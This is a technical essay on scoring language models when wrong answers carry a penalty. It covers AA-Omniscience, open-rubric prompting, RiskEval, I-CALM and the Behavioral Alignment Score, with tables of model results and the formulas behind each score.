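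The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the original questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and kept those that were hard for leading models. They acknowledge that this could favour OpenAI's models. Each question has one short answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

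Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. Their instructions are to make it clear if they don't know, because this is better than a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The score is 100 times the net benefit at L = 1, so the implied threshold is 0.5. Artificial Analysis first called it the Omniscience Index and now calls it the net score.

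The company also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not correct.

The denominator of this rate excludes correct answers and includes abstentions, so the rate is not the share of answers that are wrong, though it is easy to misread that way. A model with 60 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 25%, although only about 14% of its answers were wrong.

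At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had a higher accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions and had a net score of about −10.

A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could use a penalty of 0.5. But the ranking is right for a user with L = 1, because 33 of the models did more harm than good on these questions. Lowering the penalty would raise their scores without making them more useful to that user. The low scores also reflect the choice of hard questions, so they don't show that the same models would do harm on everyday ones.

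### The leaders in November 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

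In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11%.

These figures show how often each model was wrong. For Fable 5.1, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, 68 − 46 = 22%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, let A be the share correct and W the share wrong. The net score gives A − W = 0.54, and the hallucination rate gives W = 0.11(1 − A), so A ≈ 0.586 and W ≈ 0.046.

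With these shares, anyone can calculate the scores at other penalties. The table gives points per hundred questions, calculated from the published figures:

| L | t | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 18 | −130 |

The two models swap places at L ≈ 0.54, or t ≈ 0.35. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact value of L could be from about 0.48 to 0.60. At the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, the models would be practically tied, and first place could depend on which 3,000 questions the company chose. The eight-point lead at L = 1 is too large to be due to the choice of questions.

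At higher penalties, Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly the better choice. Fable 5.1 does worse than abstaining on everything once the penalty L exceeds about 3.1, while Gemini 4 Carbon does so only above about 12.8. Fable 5.1 is the better source for someone who can easily check an answer and loses little from a bad one.

Fable 5.1's result comes from a setup in which another model can take over. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the questions. A customer who uses the same setup gets the same mixture of models, but the score doesn't measure one model's knowledge alone.

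### What the hallucination rate hides

A model can reach a hallucination rate of zero by refusing every question. At launch, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. But a low hallucination rate sometimes went with low accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' results, 26%, and answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of the questions and had a net score of about −6.

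The same problem can affect stronger models. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2026, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. Its accuracy must have been at most about 48%, or its net score would have exceeded Fable 5.1's 46. It made fewer errors than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave at least ten fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Argon could be the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer were roughly 4 or more.

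Greater knowledge can also make a model's hallucination rate look worse. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to a hundred questions, but the first gives 40 correct answers and the second gives 70. The first model's hallucination rate is 33% and the second's is 67%, even though they make the same number of errors.

The usual reply is that nobody should read the hallucination rate on its own, and Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the net score next to it. Together, the three figures can show where an improvement came from. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Refusing more questions could not have produced both changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience,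 even though the newer model answered more often when it was uncertain. That is an improvement at L = 1, but users with a high penalty for wrong answers could be worse off.

### Its weight in the Intelligence Index

Many people see only the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations, and not these separate figures. The Index leaves out the net score and gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. In June 2026, an earlier version used weights of 8% and 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

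This choice brings the oddities of the hallucination rate into the Index. For example, a model that refused every question would receive the full 5 points for not hallucinating. By the same calculation from published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 of the 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, so Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher here, as it does on the net score.

But the weights don't correspond to any single L. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered one more question per hundred instead of abstaining, a correct answer would add about 0.09 points to its Index score and a wrong one would subtract about 0.12, so the implied penalty is 1.4.

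For Fable 5.1, a correct answer in place of an abstention would add 0.10 points for accuracy. But its 22 wrong answers would then be out of 31 responses that are not correct, instead of 32. This would raise the hallucination rate by about two percentage points and subtract 0.11 points. Given the rounding in the published figures, the two effects roughly cancel out. The model therefore gains almost nothing by correctly answering a question it now leaves blank, and loses about 0.16 points if the answer is wrong. A developer tuning the model for this part of the Index would have little reason to let it answer more questions.

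Using the net score instead would remove this problem, since a correct answer would then always add the same amount.

The Index also includes other evaluations, such as two Terminal-Bench tests that give credit only for tasks that pass every check. Artificial Analysis has therefore done part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for by adding an error penalty to a widely used ranking, but that penalty affects only a small part of the total score.

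### One penalty for every field

AA-Omniscience applies L = 1 to questions about drug doses, case law and programming languages, although the consequences of an error differ between and within these fields. Jackson and colleagues publish separate results for each domain and advise readers to choose models by domain. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. But these rankings all use the same penalty, so a hospital that needs t = 0.9 can't assume that the leader in health at t = 0.5 is the right model.

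The company's own reasoning also suggests a higher penalty. If models should never make up facts, a score that rewards an answer with a 51% chance of being correct is too lenient.

Kalai and colleagues defend fixed penalties. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the real harm, but this depends on the problem, the application and the users, so a general benchmark can't get it right for everyone. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary penalty as long as the instructions state it. The instructions in AA-Omniscience tell the model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, which is true for any L above zero, but not how much better.

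Readers can partly correct for this themselves. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H, both written as fractions, the score per question at any penalty is

A − L × H × (1 − A).

This compares models' behavior in the test as well as a decision curve does, and it needs only two published numbers. It doesn't predict what a model would do if its user told it that errors were nine times as bad as correct answers were good. Fable 5.1's −130 at L = 9 comes from decisions it made without knowing the penalty. A model that knew the penalty would score higher than the formula implies if it could adjust its caution, and the same if it couldn't.

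### Answering is not the same as stating confidence

The benchmark records whether a model chose to answer, but not a confidence score. One example in its grading instructions is a question about who invented a thought experiment in philosophy. If a model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the response counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. A reader who could check both names might find this response useful, but it gets the same score as a blank.

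The company already has some of the data a broader test would need. It asks models for a confidence score with every answer in its version of Humanity's Last Exam, another part of the Index, but the published result counts only correct answers.

The choice to answer is also worth testing. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, so withholding a doubtful answer may be better than giving it with a low confidence score.

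The net score doesn't measure how well a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, though, which is what users who set their own cut-off most need to know. Fable 5.1 gave a correct or wrong answer to 90 of every 100 questions, and about 76% of these answers were correct. If its confidence scores separated the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, a user with L = 9 could keep the 68 correct answers and earn 68 points. If the scores didn't separate them at all, the same user could do no better than reject every answer and earn nothing. The model's net score would be 46 in both cases.

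## Telling models what a wrong answer costs

If a model isn't told the penalty for errors, the penalty affects its score but not its answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to every question, as an exam might warn students that wrong answers lose marks. They call this an open rubric, as opposed to the usual closed rubric, which leaves the rule out. When unsure, a model that follows an open rubric guesses if errors carry no penalty and abstains if the penalty is high. Evaluators can test this by asking the same questions with several penalties.

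Their wording gives the model the threshold directly. For L = 3, it tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%. It also tells the model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For L = 0, it tells the model never to abstain.

Telling models never to abstain can reverse their accuracy ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on two small OpenAI models. With a closed rubric, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had therefore come from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge. But for every hundred questions, the instruction led it to give about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones.

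### Four models and a cautious method

The main experiment tests which kind of rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models, at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows the average points per question at the two lower penalties, without and then with the method.

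| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

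With a closed rubric and no penalty, the score is accuracy, and the method lowers it for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method. With an open rubric, the method raises every model's score at both penalties, and also at L = 3 and L = 9.

The closed-rubric columns also show that the method loses some correct answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, it cuts the share of wrong answers (accuracy minus the score at L = 1) from 28% to 9%. Per 100 questions, the model loses 10 correct answers and avoids 19 wrong ones, which is worthwhile once L exceeds about 0.53. GPT-5 loses 7 correct answers and avoids 30 wrong ones, so its threshold is about 0.23.

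The experiment gives stronger evidence for penalizing errors than for stating the penalty. At L = 1, the method improves every model's score with either an open or a closed rubric. The open rubric changes the conclusion only at L = 0, where it rules out abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to use a different method there, in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 in that column come from this second attempt rather than from caution.

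The scores without the method are better evidence that stating the penalty matters. Stating L = 1 raised these scores by 0.03 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 0.20 (Grok 4). The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they didn't abstain enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the method and would have done better abstaining on every question.

### RiskEval

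Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely responded to the penalty. Their framework, RiskEval, states the payoffs of the penalty game in the prompt, with L as high as 100, but leaves the model to work out the threshold.

They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, they used 128 questions at each penalty.

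At L = 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, and their accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. A second version of the prompt, which told them to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough, made almost no difference.

The models should have changed their decisions when told the penalty for a wrong answer, but not their confidence, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

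A model can lose points at a high penalty because its confidence is too high, or because it states a suitable confidence and answers anyway. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues compare each decision with the model's own stated confidence s, whether or not the answer turns out to be correct. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the decision matches the threshold rule applied to s. When a decision doesn't match, its regret is the number of points it loses on average if s is taken at face value:

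regret = (1 + L) × |s − t|.

At L = 9, where t is 0.9, a model that gives 95% confidence and answers has no regret, even if the answer is wrong. Any fault is in the estimate. If a model gives 60% confidence and answers, its expected score by its own estimate is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. Abstaining would have scored 0, so the regret is 10 × 0.3 = 3 points, and the fault is in the decision to answer.

On the two harder tests, policy consistency was high up to L = 5 and fell abruptly at L = 10. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a transition into unstable behaviour, but a model that always answers would produce the same drop. The threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.91 between those penalties, and on Humanity's Last Exam five of the ten models had an average confidence in that range.

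### An outside rule for GPT-5-nano

Wang and colleagues also calculated how many points each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold rule to the model's stated confidence. They divided the points by 1 + L so that large penalties wouldn't dominate the average. Always abstaining still scores 0. The table shows their results for GPT-5-nano, averaged over all penalties.

| Test | Average stated confidence | Model's own decisions | Outside rule |
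|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.51 | −0.339 | −0.049 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.68 | 0.156 | 0.264 |
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.434 | 0.425 |

On GPQA Diamond, the outside rule scores higher than both the model's own decisions and always abstaining. It accepts answers when the penalty is low and rejects them when the penalty is high, whereas the model keeps answering even at high penalties. On GSM8K, the rule does slightly worse than the model because GPT-5-nano gets nearly every question right but is underconfident, so the rule rejects too many correct answers.

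The gap is largest on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, where the model's decisions averaged −0.688 and the outside rule averaged −0.004. At L = 10, a score of −0.688 means losing about 7.6 points per question. Nearly all of that loss came from the model answering when its stated confidence was low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.775 with its own decisions and −0.462 with the rule. About 60% of its loss remained under the rule because its stated confidence was far too high.

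At these penalties, the outside rule scored below zero for all ten models, so a user would have done better to ignore their answers to these hard questions. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because the rule rejected most of its answers, not because its confidence picked out the correct ones. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal uncertainty, which might better match its decisions to answer.

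### Reward for abstaining or penalty for errors

In both experiments, models answer too often when the penalty for errors is high, but the results differ on whether raising the penalty makes models more cautious. Differences between the prompts may explain part of this discrepancy. The open rubric tells the model to abstain below a given probability, while the basic RiskEval prompt only lists the payoffs and asks for the model's "best answer". The open-rubric experiment also used four flagship models, whereas RiskEval included several smaller and cheaper ones.

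Another difference is that the open rubric gives credit for abstaining, while RiskEval sets a penalty for errors. The two are equivalent in theory, but models may respond to them differently. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both the credit and the penalty for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. A correct answer always earned 1 point. With an error penalty of 1 and a reward r for abstaining, the expected score for answering is at least as high as the reward for abstaining when p − (1 − p) ≥ r, so the threshold t is (1 + r)/2.

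| Error penalty | Reward for abstaining | t | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 87.8% |
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 84.8% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |

The share of questions answered depended much more on whether the prompt offered a reward for abstaining than on the size of that reward. Adding an error penalty of 1 reduced the share by 3 percentage points, and adding a small reward for abstaining reduced it by another 16. Quadrupling the reward reduced it by only 4 more, although t rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

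Extreme payoffs make this clearer. Zong and colleagues asked the model for a best guess whenever it abstained, to count the wrong answers it withheld. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, it withheld 48% of its wrong answers at an error penalty of 1 and 47% at a penalty of 100, where t is above 0.99. Raising the reward to 40 increased the share of wrong answers withheld to 78%. Abstaining then earns more than a correct answer, so the model should never answer, but it still gave 68% of its correct answers.

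I-CALM, the full method, adds a short list of principles to the payoffs, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, these principles lowered the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 68.9% to 56.4%, a much larger change than any increase in the reward between 0.2 and 0.8 produced. Of those answers, 64.5% were correct, but under the announced payoffs answering is worthwhile only when the answer is at least 70% likely to be correct. The model therefore earned 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining.

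Zong and colleagues also tried an outside rule that accepted the same number of answers as I-CALM, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. With GPT-5 mini, 67.7% of the accepted answers were correct, slightly more than with I-CALM, which relies on the model's own decision. I-CALM did better with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

These results show that reward and penalty can have different effects, but that difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the two experiments. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small check that penalized errors instead of giving credit for abstaining.

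### The same wording with smaller models

Moon used the open-rubric wording on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which helps show how much the choice of model matters. On average, they abstained slightly less as t rose, from 24% of questions at t = 0.5 to 20% at t = 0.75 and 19% at t = 0.9. They should have abstained more, as the leading models generally did.

Moon then added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Abstention rose to 93%, 91% and 92% at the same three thresholds. An evaluator who tested only t = 0.75 could have mistaken the rise from 20% to 91% for a response to the threshold. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the added line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

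Other changes of wording had large effects. At t = 0.75, the model abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. When the prompt just allowed the model to say it didn't know, without mentioning a threshold, it abstained 55% of the time.

Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent. A model whose beliefs don't depend on the threshold may answer a question at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9, but it should not abstain at 0.5 and answer at 0.9. In one version, decisions on up to 40% of the questions broke this rule, although some of these reversals could be noise.

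The same problem affects experiments that compare one stated penalty with none. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives newer Claude, Gemini and GPT models problems whose specifications are sometimes impossible to meet. In one condition, the prompt states that a wrong answer loses nine points and that the model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. The paper notes that this also reminds the model that it can decline, so any effect combines the payoff with the reminder. To separate the two, evaluators need to test at least two penalties in otherwise identical prompts.

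The penalties also need to be far enough apart. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and varies both the penalty and the instruction to abstain. Moon cites it as evidence that the instruction matters more than the size of the penalty. But its scoring gives 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, so t ranges only from 0.11 to 0.33. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly might change few of its decisions over that range.

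These experiments suggest that both the model and the wording matter. The same rubric changed the behavior of leading models but not small ones, while slight changes in wording had a large effect on the small models. Running the RiskEval prompt on the four models from the open-rubric experiment would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody has done this yet.

### When the model already has the probability

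RiskEval relies on the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. Moon avoided this by stating in the prompt the probability that the model's earlier answer was correct. The prompt also included that answer and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

A model that states a probability of 70% should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9, while one that states 95% should answer at both thresholds. Moon combined such cases into a measure that is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The average was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained no real question and answer, so the models applied the rule a little better in the abstract.

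Some of the small models' decisions depended on their own assessment of the answer as well as the stated probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the decision. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B (0.46) and Phi-4 (0.31), did much better. But when they had to decide about their own answers without a supplied probability, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points, even with the line that named abstaining as an option. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily make the same comparison when it answers a question.

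### Training a model to follow the threshold

If instructions are not enough, developers can train models on the scoring rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* puts the requested threshold in the prompt and uses the same rule for training and evaluation. According to the paper, this gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of success.

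Moon trained one of the small models, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, an untrained threshold where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But it lost most of this caution when Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, answering 93% of questions at t = 0.75.

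Jiang studies how many examples any learner needs to score well at a given threshold. The analysis covers yes-or-no questions with error-free labels and measures the shortfall from a perfect score (1 for an abstention, 1 + L for an error). Up to t = 0.5, the option to abstain doesn't improve the best guaranteed score. Above that, its benefit depends on what is being learned.

The option to abstain helps most with arbitrary facts, where knowing some answers gives no information about the others. A guess about an unseen fact is then a coin toss, with an average shortfall of (1 + L)/2. Abstaining reduces the shortfall to 1, from 2 at t = 0.75 and from 5 at t = 0.9.

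Suppose there are 1,000 such facts, all equally likely to come up. After 1,000 random examples, a learner has still not seen about 37% of them. If it abstains on those, its shortfall is 0.37 at either threshold. A learner that always answers would need about 1,700 examples to do as well at t = 0.75, and about 2,600 at t = 0.9.

Abstaining helps much less when the answer is "no" for all but a few of a very large number of items. "No" is then probably correct for an unseen item. In the hardest cases, its chance of being correct is close to t, so answering "no" and abstaining have almost the same expected score. Jiang proves that the option to abstain then reduces the shortfall by a factor of less than 2 if there are enough items and examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 + L, which is 2.5 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.75.

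So a higher threshold can require much more data for some subjects and no extra data for others. The theory gives no figure for a language model, which can't look up which facts appeared in its training data. A model that has learned to abstain well on obscure birthdays may need many more examples to abstain well on questions with rare exceptions.

### When nobody states a penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. A model could therefore do well with open rubrics and still guess too often in ordinary use. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate was 63.2% without a rubric and 1.5% with an instruction never to abstain, which shows how much a model's behaviour with and without instructions can differ.

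The objection is strongest for general chatbots. To find out what their users will experience, evaluators need to leave the penalty out of the prompt and apply it afterwards. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with L = 4 for products that retrieve documents before answering, to measure how the products behave as sold.

The objection is weaker for a company that builds a model into its own software. The company may know what an error costs, and it can put the penalty in the model's instructions even if users never mention one. An open-rubric test then measures something the company needs to know, as long as the test uses the company's instructions and several penalties. If the company has reliable confidence scores, it can also leave the penalty out of the prompt and apply the threshold itself.

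Neither approach tests whether a model can work out the stakes for itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's load limit. They suggest that closed-rubric tests with a suitable penalty for each question could measure whether models recognize such differences, although assigning those penalties would be difficult.

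## Scoring twelve models' stated confidence across all penalties

The outside rule in the RiskEval experiment needs only an answer and a stated confidence from the model. Changing the penalty changes which answers the rule accepts, but one set of answers is enough to calculate the score at any penalty. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) average that score over every threshold t from 0 to 1 to get the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS).

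### From one penalty to all of them

Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence s. Users with a threshold of s or less accept it, and the rest abstain and score 0. If the answer is correct, each user who accepts it earns 1, so the average over all thresholds is s. If it is wrong, a user with threshold t loses L = t/(1 − t), which is the same as 1/(1 − t) − 1. The average is then

∫₀ˢ [1 − 1/(1 − t)] dt = s + ln(1 − s),

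where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Stated confidence | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 gains 0.09 points if the answer is correct and loses 2.2 if it is wrong.

A model's BAS is its average score across its answers. A model that always abstains scores 0. The highest BAS a model can reach is its accuracy, which requires a confidence of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one.

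In the earlier example of ten answers, method A scores −0.10 on BAS and method B scores 0.20, although A did better on ECE, AUROC and AURC.

BAS is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

ps + (1 − p)[s + ln(1 − s)] = s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

The derivative with respect to s is (p − s)/(1 − s), which is positive when s < p and negative when s > p, so the best report is s = p.

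BAS treats all thresholds equally, but it gives heavy weight to users with large penalties. On the scale used earlier for the Brier score and log loss, the two mistakes have losses of t and 1 − t. The penalty game divides both by 1 − t, which gives t/(1 − t) and 1. BAS therefore has a threshold weight of 1/(1 − t), compared with a constant for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for log loss. Values of the penalty L from 0 to 9 carry as much weight as those from 9 to 99, or from 99 to 999.

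This is almost the same as log loss at high thresholds but differs at low ones, because log loss also gives unlimited weight to users who lose almost nothing from an error. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.6, but its BAS is only 0.99 lower than it would be with full confidence.

### Twelve models on three tests

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to late-2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, so the results describe earlier systems. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and could not abstain. The questions came from SimpleQA, MedQA (multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam) and AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students).

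| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA accuracy | MedQA BAS | AIME accuracy | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | −0.63 | 91.8% | 0.76 | 65.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | −1.30 | 91.3% | 0.70 | 11.7% | −5.06 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 91.0% | 0.74 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Grok 3 | 32.9% | −0.90 | 91.0% | 0.73 | 55.0% | 0.21 |
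| Mistral Large | 28.7% | −1.09 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 43.3% | −0.31 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.86 | 86.9% | 0.68 | 85.0% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 84.0% | 0.57 | 8.3% | −3.81 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | −1.26 | 84.8% | 0.57 | 30.0% | −1.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 79.8% | 0.48 | 11.7% | −5.01 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | −1.63 | 80.0% | 0.47 | 5.0% | −1.68 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 15.0% | −6.52 |

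All twelve models have a negative BAS on SimpleQA, so a group of users spread evenly over the thresholds would have done better to ignore the models. On MedQA, all twelve scores are positive.

Much of that difference comes from accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right can claim high confidence without much harm. To separate the two, imagine that a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy a. Its BAS would be

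a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

The baseline is the score users could get from knowing only a model's average accuracy. On MedQA, the baseline calculated from GPT-4o's published accuracy is 0.70, the same as its actual BAS, so that score is no evidence that its stated confidence helps users decide which of its answers to trust. Stated confidence scored above the baseline for Mistral Large (0.51 against 0.41) and Grok 3 Mini (0.68 against 0.60), but below it for Phi-4 (0.39 against 0.49).

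Wu and colleagues' best evidence for a separate metric is a comparison of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on SimpleQA. The two models score nearly the same on the usual metrics, ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS is −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence very close to 1. This has little effect on ECE, which grows only in proportion to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Raising a wrong answer's confidence from 0.9 to 0.9999 widens the gap by 0.1 but lowers its BAS from −1.40 to −8.21. If a quarter of a model's answers changed this way, its ECE would rise by about 2.5 percentage points and its BAS would fall by 1.7, which is the difference between these two models' BAS.

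For many users, however, that gap makes no difference. Someone with L = 9 accepts a wrong answer stated at 95% or 99.99% confidence and loses nine points either way. Llama 3.3 is worse for users with thresholds between those two values, who would have rejected the answer at 95%.

### Asking for three candidates

A different prompt raised BAS considerably. Wu and colleagues asked five of the models for their three most likely answers instead of one, with confidences that add up to 1. They also tried self-reflection, in which a model answers and then judges its answer. The table shows BAS on SimpleQA.

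| Model | One answer | Self-reflection | Three candidates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Asking for three candidates worked best for every model, and it takes only one call. Accuracy and AURC hardly changed, so neither the answers nor their ranking improved. The method probably helps because any confidence a model gives to its second and third candidates is no longer available for the first. This removes many claims of near-certainty, which BAS penalizes most.

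All the scores stayed below zero, though. The new prompt made following the stated confidence less harmful, but still no better than abstaining on everything.

### What recalibration recovered

Recalibration helped more. Wu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000. They describe the improvement as substantial, and it is when measured by ECE. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies in the main benchmark, shows the score that a constant confidence would get.

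| Model | Accuracy | ECE, before → after | BAS, before → after | BAS of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 88.6% → 3.6% | −3.86 → 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 64.2% → 6.0% | −0.66 → 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.7% → 1.7% | −0.88 → 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% → 1.5% | −2.97 → 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% → 1.8% | −3.63 → 0.004 | 0.004 |

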